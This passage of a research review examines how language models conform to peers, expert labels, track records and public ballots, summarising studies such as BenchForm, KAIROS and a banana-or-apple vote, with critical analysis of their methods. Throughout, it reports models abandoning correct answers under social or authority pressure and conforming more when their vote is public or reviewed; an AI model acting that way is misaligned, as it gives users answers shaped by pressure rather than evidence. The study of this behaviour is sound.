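| Mistral Small 3.2, Qwen 2.5 | More switching when entropy was zero; no steeper rise with uncertainty |
| GPT-5.4 | No more switching when entropy was zero; a steeper rise with uncertainty |
| Olmo 3.1 | More switching when entropy was zero and a steeper rise with uncertainty |

GPT-5.4 comes closest to what the benchmark implies. Guo and colleagues interpret the extra switching at zero entropy as a tendency to defer to authority that is unrelated to gaps in knowledge. But zero-entropy answers can be wrong, and a panel of economists gives the model a better reason to reconsider than an anonymous suggestion does. Qwen 2.5's switching rate also had little room to rise more steeply with uncertainty, because even with the neutral wording it switched nearly every time when uncertainty was highest.

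The three wordings differ in more than authority. The authoritative version moves the opinion from the user to a third party, mentions a recent review and, for economics, replaces one person with a panel. Hu and Qu found that most of their professors' extra influence came from the panel framing rather than the word "expert". A cleaner test would keep the user's statement the same and change only the user's profession.

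### The number who agree

Cho and colleagues also varied how many peers agreed with the model and how many preferred its second choice. GPT-4o mini's switching followed these numbers most closely when the prompt summarised them. When the prompt stated the percentage on each side, the correlation between switching and the majority in the model's favour was −0.37 on factual questions and −0.56 on opinions. When it listed the same answers one by one, the correlations were only −0.14 and −0.33. Adding each peer's reasons weakened them further, to −0.07 and −0.15, and raised the switch rate on factual questions from about 21% to 30%. Giving less weight to the numbers may be sensible there, because reasons are better evidence than a head count. The model also switched more when the opposing peers came first, although order should not matter, whereas Kawada and Kellis found that the latest message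 had more influence.

An apparent effect of peers' status can also come from their number. Qu and colleagues gave between one and five of six peers a title such as "team leader" or "research director" and had them all back one answer, while the untitled peers backed another. As the number of titled peers rose from one to five, models switched to their answer more often, by about 30 percentage points when it was right and 28 when it was wrong. The researchers conclude that authority labels draw models toward an answer whether or not it is correct, but support for that answer also rose from one peer in six to five in six, so the increase might have occurred without any titles. Another part of the study isolates the label better. When six peers were divided between right and wrong answers, giving one of them a title raised the share of correct answers that models abandoned from 15.6% to 20.6%.

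The same study reports that agreement among peers misleads models more than it corrects them. It compared unanimous groups of six peers with a divided group, in which three peers chose the right answer and the other three each chose a different wrong one. When all six peers were wrong, models lost 62.9% of their correct answers, up from 15.6% with the divided group. When all six were right, models corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers, up from 32.7%. The divided group already favoured the right answer, so a unanimous correct group had less to add. When Hu and Qu used a panel of experts, it overturned 79% of correct answers by pushing each model towards its most plausible wrong answer, and it corrected 78% of wrong answers.

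One repeated claim can sway models more than several speakers can. Hu and Qu compared an unattributed line, repeated up to six times, with the same number of lines from differently named speakers. A single unattributed line overturned 91.6% of correct answers, and a line from a single named speaker overturned 51.3%. With six lines, the figures were 74.7% for the repeated line and 62.7% for the named speakers. Adding speakers increased their influence, as it should, but six speakers still had less influence than the repeated line, even though its copies added no new information.

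The size of the majority needed to change a model's answer can depend on the type of question and the model's initial answer. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, measured what share of peers had to disagree before a model changed its answer half the time. For questions about attitudes, 63% was enough to turn a "yes" into a "no", but turning a "no" into a "yes" took 93%. For questions about values and opinions, by contrast, "yes" was harder to change than "no".

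Breaking the majority's unanimity gave mixed results. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, adding one participant who gave a different wrong answer greatly reduced conformity in Gemma 2 and Llama 3. Soffer and colleagues added a peer who gave the correct answer, which should reduce conformity to the wrong one in any model that treats answers as evidence. When the majority came from the model's own group, a correct dissenter from that group barely changed conformity (16.4%, against 16.7% without a dissenter), and one from the other group raised it to 21.4%. By the benchmark, a model should move away from an answer because of who gave it only if that peer is wrong more often than chance, and nothing in the prompts suggested that.

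## Experiments that let the model see others' track records

People often decide how much to trust a colleague by how often she has been right, whatever her job title. A language model can do the same if its prompt includes earlier exchanges, but a track record is harder to use than a label such as "expert". The model has to count each adviser's successes and failures, keep the advisers apart, and decide what the record implies about a new question. Often it must also work out which earlier answers were right, because they haven't been marked.

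Suppose Ann got 8 of 10 earlier questions right and Ben got 3 of 10. If the model began with no idea of their accuracy, and so treated every figure from 0% to 100% as equally likely, Bayes' rule gives an estimated accuracy of

(number right + 1) / (number of answers + 2),

which is 75% for Ann and 33% for Ben. Both estimates are closer to 50% than the raw scores because ten answers are a small sample. If Ann then answers yes to a new yes/no question and Ben answers no, yes has a probability of 86%. If both answer yes, the probability is only 60%, less than if Ann had answered alone, because Ben is wrong more often than he is right.

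### Peers who were right before, or wrong before

In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) built BenchForm, a test with five protocols and 3,299 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language tasks. The tested model answers last, after six scripted peers who normally all give the same answer.

| Protocol | Peers' answers in five earlier rounds | Peers' answers in the final round |
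|---|---|---|
| Raw | No peers | No peers |
| Correct Guidance | No earlier rounds | Right |
| Wrong Guidance | No earlier rounds | Wrong |
| Trust | Right | Wrong |
| Doubt | Wrong | Right |

The next table gives the percentage of questions that each model got wrong under each of three protocols, counting only the questions it answered correctly on its own. Weng and colleagues call this percentage the conformity rate.

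| Model | Wrong Guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 95.3 | 79.4 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.1 | 54.6 | 70.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.3 | 31.5 | 91.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7 | 28.4 | 66.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7 | 44.4 | 69.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.2 | 15.6 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9 | 30.5 | 30.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 15.3 | 43.2 |
| GPT-4o | 24.4 | 37.9 | 26.6 |

The second prediction implies that models should yield more in the Trust protocol than under Wrong Guidance, because the peers give wrong answers in both but have answered earlier questions correctly in Trust. GPT-4o and the four open models with at least 70 billion parameters yielded more, though Qwen2 72B's increase was tiny. The four smaller models yielded less. Perhaps only the larger models could tell that the peers had been right. The prompts did not mark the earlier answers as right or wrong, and the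 models had to respond without reasoning step by step, so they had little opportunity to check the peers' answers to five difficult problems.

In the Doubt protocol, the peers give the right answer, which is also the answer the model gave on its own, so a model that gets the question wrong has moved away from the group rather than conformed to it. Weng and colleagues infer from the high Doubt rates that models learn doubt more readily than trust. But abandoning an answer that peers share isn't comparable with adopting one they suggest, and the study doesn't report how often models abandon correct answers when peers with no track record agree with them.

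A rational model would sometimes move away from the peers' answer. The formula above gives a source with five wrong answers out of five an estimated accuracy of 14%, and six peers who always agree should count as roughly one source. On a four-option question, such a source's support for an answer halves its odds against each alternative, so the model should drop its answer only if it had considered another option at least half as likely as its own. On a two-option question, it should drop any answer it held with less than 86% confidence. Llama 3.1 8B dropped 91.2% of its correct answers, which is hard to justify unless it was unsure of nearly all of them.

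Both results could also come from the models imitating their own earlier behaviour without assessing anyone's reliability. In the published example of the Doubt protocol, one participant, apparently the tested model, had given the right answer in the earlier round while all the others gave the same wrong one. A model imitating this behaviour would disagree with the group again. In the Trust example, everyone had agreed, so the model would agree again.

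Showing the model one earlier round had more effect than adding four more. When its peers were wrong, Llama 3 70B abandoned 14.7% of its correct answers if the peers had no record, 33.9% after one round in which they had been right, and 44.4% after five such rounds. One right answer is weak evidence of reliability, so the large first increase suggests that something besides the record, such as the changed format, contributed to it.

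Another BenchForm variation tests whether a model matches track records to the right peers. Weng and colleagues had three of the six peers answer wrongly earlier and correctly now, and the other three do the reverse. Llama 3 70B lost 32.6% of its correct answers, more than twice as many as when six peers with no track record were unanimously wrong. This suggests that the three wrong peers gained influence from their better record, but confirming this would require a control with the same split and no history.

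Asking Llama 3 70B to double-check its answer roughly halved its losses, to 22.8% in the Trust protocol and 35.2% in the Doubt protocol. The same request raised Qwen2 72B's losses in the Trust protocol from 30.5% to 45.0%. When asked to explain answers that followed the expected pattern, Llama cited the others' influence in 63% of cases and Qwen in 3%. The models explained similar behaviour so differently that their explanations are a poor guide to whether either had used the others' track record.

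### Peers who used to agree with the model

Song, Pala and colleagues varied the record in finer steps in *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models* (2026). Their test, KAIROS, simulates a quiz in which the peers have agreed with the model's own answers in 0% to 100% of earlier rounds. In the current round, the peers either support or oppose the model's original answer.

An earlier version of the study, *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025), gives detailed figures for Qwen 2.5 14B. It divides opposition into "easy" and "hard". Judging from the results, when the model had been wrong, peers in the easy version offered the right answer and peers in the hard version offered another wrong one.

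| Qwen's response | Peers had never agreed with it | Peers had always agreed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a correct answer that peers supported | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| Kept a correct answer against easy opposition | 73.6% | 51.2% |
| Kept a correct answer against hard opposition | 67.5% | 54.0% |
| Corrected a wrong answer under easy opposition | 67.1% | 72.5% |
| Corrected a wrong answer that peers supported | 9.2% | 2.9% |

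KAIROS tests the second prediction more directly than BenchForm does, because it varies the peers' track record over a full range for each kind of answer they give. As predicted, peers who had always agreed with Qwen more often got it to change its answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. But this extra influence did more harm than good. Against easy opposition, the share of correct answers that Qwen abandoned rose by 22 percentage points, while the share of wrong answers that it corrected rose by only 5 points.

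Peers who had never agreed with Qwen before still influenced it considerably. Qwen gave up between a quarter and a third of its correct answers when they opposed it, compared with about 5% when they supported it, so ordinary instability probably does not explain most of the change.

Agreement is only an indirect sign of accuracy. If Qwen got 70% of the earlier questions right, a peer who always agreed with it was also right 70% of the time, and one who never agreed was right at most 30% of the time. It therefore makes sense to trust the first peer more than the second. But the first peer has not been more accurate than Qwen, so there is no general reason to prefer that peer's answer when the two finally disagree.

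Past agreement could also influence the model by building rapport, the term Song and colleagues use. Deutsch and Gerard connected normative influence with solidarity, and a group that has always agreed with the model might have that kind of influence over it. The experiment can't separate this effect from an inference about the peers' accuracy. A test could separate them by using peers who had disagreed with the model mainly on questions where it was wrong, since these peers would have high accuracy but low rapport with the model.

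KAIROS also reports that, before any extra training, the models' confidence averaged 0.88 when they kept a correct answer and 0.58 when they corrected a wrong one. This difference fits the first prediction, but models tend to be more confident when they are right, so it might have appeared even if confidence had no effect on deference. The peers' past rate of agreement changed the models' answers but barely changed their confidence.

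Song and colleagues report that models lost more correct answers than they gained. That balance depends partly on how many answers were right to begin with. If a model starts with 70% right, abandons 30% of those and corrects 40% of its errors, it loses 21 points, gains 12 and ends at 61%. It also depends on how often the experimenters make the peers wrong, so a net loss doesn't by itself show that the model weighed the peers' answers badly.

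Larger models resisted peer influence more in KAIROS. Qwen 2.5 kept 67% of its correct answers at 3 billion parameters and 74% at 14 billion. However, the detailed results cover only five models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

### Swapping the reliable and unreliable peers

A model might fail to use a track record because its training never rewarded doing so. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, changed this for two small models, Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. They trained the models by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that earn a reward, and rewarded correct final answers.

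Each model was trained in three set-ups. In the first, it saw only the question. In the second, it also saw two peers' answers to five earlier questions, followed by their answers to the current one. The third added the peers' reasoning on the current question. One peer was always right and the other always wrong, on both the earlier and current questions, but the prompt didn't indicate which answers were correct.

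Zhou and colleagues then changed the peers' behaviour in two tests. In the swap test, the peer with the perfect record gave a wrong answer and the other gave the right one. A model that relied on the record should therefore do very badly. In the other test, both peers were wrong. These are the accuracies when the models saw the peers' answers without reasoning:

| Model and questions | Trained without peers | Usual peers | Swapped peers | Both peers wrong |
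|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Math500 (mathematics) | 64.9% | 73.0% | 62.2% | 5.4% |
| Llama, Math500 | 37.8% | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.5% |
| Qwen, LiveCode (programming) | 63.5% | 75.7% | 67.6% | 12.2% |
| Llama, LiveCode | 43.2% | 59.5% | 51.4% | 5.4% |

The swap changed accuracy by only 8 to 11 percentage points, and Llama's accuracy on Math500 rose. Qwen's fell from 73.0% to 62.2%. If Qwen followed the record on some Math500 questions and chose between the two answers on their merits on the rest, this fall implies that it followed the record on about 11% of them. That estimate is shaky because the percentages fit a test set of just 37 questions, which would mean Qwen answered four fewer correctly after the swap.

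Qwen's 73.0% with the usual peers is better evidence that it had not learned to use the record. One peer was always right, so a model that identified that peer and copied its answers would have scored 100%. The history contained enough information to identify it. A model that could solve only half of the old problems would have a 97% chance of solving at least one of the five, and only the reliable peer's answer would match that solution. Some of the model's mistakes might match the unreliable peer's answers, but comparing all five problems should usually favour the reliable peer.

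The collapse when both peers were wrong is too large to be noise. Zhou and colleagues call it blind conformity, but their training encouraged it. One of the two peers was always right during training, so the models never earned a reward by rejecting both answers. Choosing one of the two answers was the best policy, and the models kept following it when both peers were wrong. The result shows that training can easily teach a model to depend on others, but it doesn't show how a model without that training would behave.

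When the models could also read the peers' reasoning, Qwen scored 86.5% on Math500 with the usual peers, 81.1% after the swap and 48.7% when both peers were wrong. Qwen could check the reasoning, so it could often recognise the right answer regardless of which peer gave it.

### Judging the peers before seeing the question

Zhou and colleagues propose dividing the task into two stages. In the first, the model sees only the history and writes a summary of how reliable each peer has been. In the second, it sees its summary, the new question and the peers' new answers, but not the history. The model writes the summary before it sees the new answers, so they can't affect its assessment of the peers.

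The division helped even without training. On LiveCode, with answers only, it raised Qwen 2.5 3B from 50.0% to 75.7% and Llama 3.2 3B from 37.8% to 63.5%. The models evidently had some ability to judge a record but did not use it when the history and the new question appeared together.

Zhou and colleagues then added a reward for correctly naming the most reliable peer at the end of the first stage. The table shows how Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy changed after each kind of training.

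| Training | Math500, answers only | LiveCode, answers only | Math500, with reasoning | LiveCode, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, reward for the final answer | 73.0% | 75.7% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Two stages, reward for the final answer | 75.7% | 77.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |
| Two stages, extra reward for naming the reliable peer | 81.1% | 89.2% | 100% | 100% |

The extra reward worked only with two stages. In the one-stage version, it lowered accuracy from 73.0% to 62.2% on Math500 and from 75.7% to 55.4% on LiveCode with answers only. Zhou and colleagues found that the model had learned to guess which peer was reliable from superficial features of the current answers instead of from the history.

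### Keeping the record outside the model

Someone who runs a group of models can also track their reliability for them. In *Σ-Mem*, Feng, Yang and Poria (2026) built a memory that stores how well each peer has done on each kind of task. After every question, an outside source such as an answer key supplies the correct result, and the memory updates each peer's record while the language models themselves stay unchanged.

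For each peer p, the memory holds a grid of numbers, or matrix, Mₚ. The system also turns every question into a list of numbers of length 1, φ, which represents the kind of task. The update is

Mₚ ← γMₚ + ηcφφᵀ,

where c is +1 if the peer was right and −1 if it was wrong, η sets how much one result counts, and γ, which is slightly below 1, makes old results fade. To estimate how reliable the peer will be on a new question φ′, the system calculates

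score = φ′ᵀMₚφ′ = η Σ γᵃ c (φ · φ′)²,

where a is the number of questions since each result. The score is a tally of right answers minus wrong ones, in which recent results and similar questions count for more. If all ten earlier questions were of the same kind as the new one and none had faded, Ann's 8 out of 10 would score 6η and Ben's 3 out of 10 would score −4η. A question of an unrelated kind, for which φ · φ′ is 0, would add nothing.

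A second matrix records which peers tend to be right or wrong together, so that the system can discount agreement between peers who share errors. In the main version, a central language model judges whether to trust each peer's answer while the memory shifts the model's internal activity according to that peer's record. The system then combines these judgements with the second matrix to select one peer's answer.

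The main test used three small peer models, one each for mathematics, programming, and answering from retrieved documents. Feng and colleagues varied how much they changed which peer was reliable. At the 50% level, half the history supported the original pattern of reliability and half supported the new one. Each cell gives accuracy without the memory, then with it.

| Central model | 0% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
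|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 61.0 / 63.9 | 52.9 / 56.4 | 50.5 / 62.7 | 46.2 / 71.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 66.9 / 67.7 | 67.7 / 63.8 | 66.3 / 66.3 | 66.1 / 69.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 66.5 / 71.8 | 68.9 / 66.0 | 69.7 / 71.4 | 71.0 / 77.0 |

The smallest model gained the most from the memory. Without it, the model chose the mathematics peer on more than 1,800 of the 2,685 questions at every level, even when another peer had become more reliable. But it apparently had no record to consult, so this doesn't show that it would have ignored one. The comparison shows that having a record helps, but not whether a model could have kept its own if the prompt had included the past results.

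At the 50% level, the memory reduced accuracy for four of the five central models. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the memory faithfully reflecting an ambiguous history. Under the rational benchmark, however, an ambiguous record should have little influence, and the central model should rely on its own judgement. The memory instead increased the share of questions on which Qwen3.5 9B chose the programming peer from 38% to 71%. Either the stored record was less balanced than the history, or the system gave it too much weight.

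The memory also helped, though less, on six sets of questions from outside its training subjects. Routing each question to the peer with the highest score, before any peer had answered, was about 60.7% accurate, compared with 59.1% for majority voting and 57.5% for always using the best single peer. Accuracy was 61.3% when Qwen3.5 9B made the final choice guided by the memory. A simple tally did nearly as well as a tally plus a small language model.

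All these gains depend on someone marking the answers right or wrong. Accuracy rose as Feng and colleagues increased the share of questions with marked answers from 5% to 100%. A chatbot rarely learns whether a user who corrected it was right, so even with a good memory it would often have little information about that user's reliability.

### Newer and larger models

The central models in Σ-Mem had at most 9 billion parameters, and all eleven models in BenchForm date from 2023 or 2024. Zhou and colleagues tested more capable systems, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, using their two-stage method without extra training. This time they used four peers and five earlier rounds. In the harder version, one peer was always right and the other three were always wrong. A single language model generated all four peers' answers in that version.

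The table gives results on 90 MMLU-Pro questions when only the peers' answers were visible. In the first stage, the models had to name the most trustworthy peer. The published swap results do not include GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro.

| Model | Alone | Peers, no history | Two-stage method | Two-stage method, swapped peers | Reliable peer identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 83.3% | 87.8% | 77.8% | 93.3% |
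| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 84.4% | 87.8% | 78.9% | 98.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 84.4% | 97.8% | 66.7% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.4% | 85.6% | 88.9% | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.8% | 91.1% | 96.7% | – | – |

These models could track how often each peer had been right, at least when the prompt asked them to and the records were as different as five out of five and none out of five. They differed in how much they used those records. Gemini 3 Flash identified the reliable peer on 97.8% of questions and had the same accuracy, as if it had copied that peer's answers. When Zhou and colleagues swapped the peers, its accuracy fell to 66.7%, well below what it achieved alone, as one would expect from a model that trusts a good record.

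GPT-5-mini identified the reliable peer almost every time but was only 87.8% accurate, so on about one question in nine it must have wrongly overruled the peer it had just named as the most trustworthy. The formula at the start of this section implies that, with ten options, a model should side with a peer who has been right five times out of five over one who has been wrong all five times, unless it was already about 97% sure of the other answer. GPT-5-mini seems either to have been that sure of some wrong answers or to have given the peers' records too little weight. The experiment did not measure its confidence, so we can't tell which.

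The records helped less when the peers were four different models answering as well as they could. The strongest of these peers, Gemini 3 Flash, was so close in accuracy to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro that neither had much to learn from it. With answers only, the two-stage method raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 85.6% to 86.7%, a difference of one question, and lowered Gemini 3 Pro's from 87.8% to 85.6%.

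In these comparisons, the larger models either were given no history or were told to assess it in a separate first stage. The comparisons therefore don't show whether the larger models would use a record without that instruction, and the small models' results suggest they might behave quite differently. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro are also older than the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models that Shapira and colleagues tested with source labels.

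## Experiments that add social pressure without adding information

An expert label or a good track record gives a model a reason to think that a source is right. People also go along with others because the others expect it, which Deutsch and Gerard called normative influence. The students in their experiment made more errors face to face than behind partitions. To test for normative influence in models, an experimenter has to keep the evidence the same and change who will see the model's answer or what will follow from it. The evidence is equally informative in public and in private, so informational influence should not change. If a model conforms more when others can see its answer, normative influence is a possible explanation.

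Written prompts suit this kind of test because one sentence about who will see the answer can be the only difference between two conditions. Zhu and colleagues note that critics faulted Asch's experiments with people for not controlling eye contact and stray remarks between the confederates and the subject.

### A vote between two fruits

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) asked six models to vote on whether a group should display a banana or an apple in a room. Each model played one of 20 people at a meeting that would decide by majority. The researchers gave the model a "current private preference", say for the apple, and told it that it had informally asked some of the others, who all preferred the banana. The model had to reply with only its vote, so it could not reason in writing first.

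The researchers chose a question without a correct answer so that the peers' opinions would carry little information. They ran each condition 120 times for each number of peers and swapped the two fruits to cancel out any general preference for one of them. The conformity rate was the share of votes for the peers' fruit.

The study then compared pairs of prompts. One pair contrasted a secret ballot with a named one, in which the whole group could see each vote. Other pairs varied whether the vote would count in the model's performance review, and whether the peers were regular teammates or strangers it would never work with again. A final pair tested informational influence by varying whether the peers had seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting.

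| Change in the prompt | Models that conformed more | Models that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Named ballot instead of secret | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5, Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-5.1, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Vote counts in performance review | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5, Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Peers are regular teammates | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B |
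| Peers have seen the room | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5, Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |

With four peers, four of the six models conformed more when the ballot was named. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the names but conformed much more when its performance review was at stake. Llama 3.1 8B did not respond even to peers who had seen the room, so its lack of response is not specific to social pressure. Llama 3.1 70B already voted with its peers every time under a named ballot, so teammates could not increase its conformity.

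The ballot comparison isolates social pressure best of these tests, because whether a vote is secret has no bearing on which fruit suits the room. The teammate comparison is weaker because regular colleagues are more likely than strangers to know the room and what the group likes, so the prompt changes the evidence as well as the social stakes.

The performance review is ambiguous in another way, because the prompt does not specify what the reviewer will reward. A model might infer that the reviewer rewards agreement with colleagues, and conforming for that reason would be normative influence. It might equally infer that the reviewer rewards good judgement, and so give its colleagues' opinions more weight as evidence. In Baron and colleagues' study, participants conformed more on the hard task when they were paid for accuracy.

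Telling Llama 3.1 70B that its vote would not count in a review must itself have lowered its conformity. The model conformed every time under a named ballot with no mention of a review, but it conformed less when told the vote would not count in one than when told it would. In the other models too, some of the gap between these two versions of the prompt may come from the reassurance rather than the threat.

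The 120 runs also provide less evidence than 120 independent observations would. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 ran at a temperature of 0, where a model gives nearly the same answer every time it sees the same prompt. Unless the prompts varied, for instance in the participant's name, 120 runs at that setting are close to one observation for each order of the fruits. Bito and colleagues report no significance tests. Running a hundred different decisions once each would better show whether the ballot effect extends beyond bananas and apples.

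### A popular speaker and a green shirt

The same researchers tested whether a speaker's popularity makes a model conform. They added a record of two earlier discussions in which a participant, agent_57, spoke first, others agreed one after another, and the group adopted its proposal by a large majority. Agent_57 then said which fruit it preferred. Four models followed agent_57 more often than they followed a speaker who did not appear in the record. One of the four was Llama 3.1 8B, which had not reacted to ballots, reviews or teammates.

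Popularity is a poor test of normative influence, though. If a group has twice adopted someone's proposals, that person may have good judgement, or may at least be good at predicting what the group will like. A model could defer to agent_57 for either reason even in a secret vote.

In another variation, the record also mentioned what people had worn. Agent_57 had worn a green shirt, and the speaker in the current meeting was someone else, in a green or yellow shirt. Three models conformed more to the speaker in green, one conformed more to the speaker in yellow, and two never conformed. Bito and colleagues suggest that an irrelevant attribute can become a mark of status, as sociologists have proposed for people.

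Chance would often produce a split of three models against one. The record also put two participants in green and only one in yellow, so models may have responded to the more frequent colour. Still, the result resembles Soffer and colleagues' finding that models conformed more to peers from their own arbitrary colour group. Neither shirt colour nor group colour is evidence of who is right, but that alone does not make the influence normative, because a green shirt does not create an expectation that the model should agree with its wearer.

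### Inside Llama 3.1 70B

If normative and informational influence work differently, they might leave different traces inside a model. Bito and colleagues looked for these in Llama 3.1 70B, which processes text in 80 successive layers. At each layer, they recorded the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, just before it produced the first token of its vote. They then subtracted the state under one prompt from the state under the other:

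Δh = h(with the condition) − h(without it).

One difference vector came from the named and secret ballots, and another from peers who had or had not seen the room. The researchers compared the two vectors, u and v, by their cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

The similarity was below 0 up to about layer 25. From about layer 30, each vector kept a fairly steady direction from layer to layer, and in the last five layers the two vectors quickly became more alike. Bito and colleagues attribute this final convergence to the model producing its vote, which is the same task in both cases. They suggest that the earlier layers may represent the two kinds of conformity differently, and describe the analysis as ongoing.

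However, the two vectors would probably differ even if the model had only one kind of conformity. One pair of prompts differs in a sentence about ballots near the beginning, and the other in a sentence about walls and lighting just before the peers' opinions. Each vector contains everything its sentence changed in the model's state, including that the text mentions ballots or lighting. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a cosine close to 0, so one would expect a low similarity between almost any two edits to a prompt. A value below 0 means the edits had partly opposite effects, but those effects may have nothing to do with conformity.

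A better comparison would use many sentences about publicity and many about the peers' knowledge, all worded differently. If the vectors then grouped by kind of influence rather than by vocabulary, wording would be a less likely explanation for the low cosine. Researchers could also add a "publicity" vector to the model's state during an unrelated decision. If the model then conformed more, that would be much stronger evidence than a low cosine.

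### What others have called normative

Several studies use the word "normative" for experiments that changed neither the audience nor the consequences. Guo and colleagues use it for cases where a model gave up an answer it had repeated every time, and they treat yielding under uncertainty as informational. In *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, Zhong and colleagues call the extra weight that models gave advisers in the legal task "normative-like".

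Guo and colleagues label influence as normative when the model is most certain, whereas Zhong and colleagues do so when uncertainty is greatest. Neither labeling follows from Deutsch and Gerard's first prediction. If uncertainty increases both normative and informational influence, a researcher cannot tell them apart by how uncertain the model was.

A model may give advice too much weight because it misjudged the evidence, so excessive deference doesn't prove that the influence is normative. A person could also yield to social pressure by exactly the amount that Bayes' rule recommends. Comparing deference with this benchmark can therefore show whether it is excessive, but can't identify its cause.

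Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model first filled the blank in ten sentences 100 times. For example, GPT-6 Luna most often supplied "relentless" to describe the destruction of a rainforest that went ahead despite protests. Each model then chose between the word it had supplied most often and a rival in a multiple-choice question, first alone and then after up to ten other participants had all picked whichever of the two it chose less often.

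| Rival to the model's favourite word | Increase in choosing the group's word, ten participants |
|---|---|
| Another word the model often wrote | 49 points |
| A word it never wrote, close in meaning | 30 points |
| A word it never wrote, fairly close in meaning | 24 points |
| A word it never wrote, far in meaning | 0 points |

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou associate the first row with informational influence and the others with normative influence, since the model adopts an answer it would not otherwise have given. They use these terms as labels for the two settings and do not claim that a model experiences social pressure.

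The pattern fits a purely informational account at least as well, because the same increase in log-odds can change probabilities by very different amounts. If the group adds 2 to the log-odds of a word that the model chose 30% of the time, the probability rises by 46 percentage points, to 76%. For a word that the model chose 1% of the time, the same increase adds only 6 points.

Another comparison in the study also counts against the labels. When models chose between a close word and a fairly close word, neither of which they had ever written, the group shifted their choices by 43 points, nearly as much as in the "informational" row. Plausibility easily explains this shift, because the two options were similarly good.

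The words far in meaning are most like Asch's lines, because the group backs an answer that plainly does not fit. Many of Asch's subjects went along with the group, but these six models did not. The experiment did not vary who would see the answer, so it can't rule out normative influence, but it provides no positive evidence of it.

### Does normative influence need a real social cost?

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj argue that human normative conformity is the wrong comparison for their models' behavior, because the models faced no social evaluation and no penalty for disagreeing. They think the models had learned to treat the label "expert" as strong evidence, or to comply with cues that call for deference to experts.

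This is a sensible reading of their own results, since they changed the speaker and not the audience, but it is weaker as a general argument. Asch's confederates didn't care whether the subject agreed with them either, but it mattered that he thought they might. A prompt that describes a named ballot puts a model in a comparable situation, and Bito and colleagues found that several models voted differently because of it. It also doesn't matter that the behaviour is learned, since people presumably learn much of theirs too.

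The dispute depends partly on whether normative influence is defined as a behaviour or a motive. The ballot experiment is some evidence that four models conform more when other people will know how they voted, even when the models have the same information. But a change in votes cannot establish that a model conforms because it wants approval or solidarity.

Most of the answer changes that researchers record as conformity may involve neither social pressure nor information. Hu and Qu used assertions attributed to no speaker, so there was no group whose approval a model could seek, yet these assertions overturned most correct answers. To measure normative influence, a study needs a baseline in which answers are private, as in a secret ballot, and should count only the additional changes that occur when answers are public.

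### Role-play and instructions

Even the ballot effect could arise without any social pressure on the model itself. The prompt describes an office meeting and gives the model a part in it. Training text contains many stories of people who keep quiet at work, and a model that continues such a story convincingly would vote with its colleagues when they can see its vote. It would be portraying normative influence without being subject to it.

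A model may also treat the sentence about the ballot as a hint. People rarely mention that a vote is public unless it matters, and here it could plausibly affect only whether to agree. Human participants also use such cues to guess what experimenters want.

In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) claims to have ruled out instruction-following as an explanation for conformity. The experiment put 20 copies of a model in a group discussion of a policy, such as a full-time return to the office. The researcher told sixteen copies to oppose the policy privately and four to support it, then asked each for its honest view, which nobody else would see. Randomly chosen copies then spoke in front of the group. Across eight models and 100 scenarios, between 64% and 94% of the private opponents did not voice opposition in public.

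The original prompts strongly encouraged this by telling opponents that others seemed to support the policy and giving them the goal of sharing their thoughts "while fitting in". YS therefore repeated the experiment without these parts.

| Model | Full prompt | No goal of fitting in | Neither the goal nor the remark about others' support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64.2% | 52.4% | 53.3% |
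| Qwen3 235B | 81.6% | 72.3% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.9% | 65.2% | 66.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.5% | 72.4% | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0% | 89.9% | 89.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.9% | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 55.4% | 52.4% |
| Kimi-K2.7 | 93.7% | 93.6% | 91.6% |

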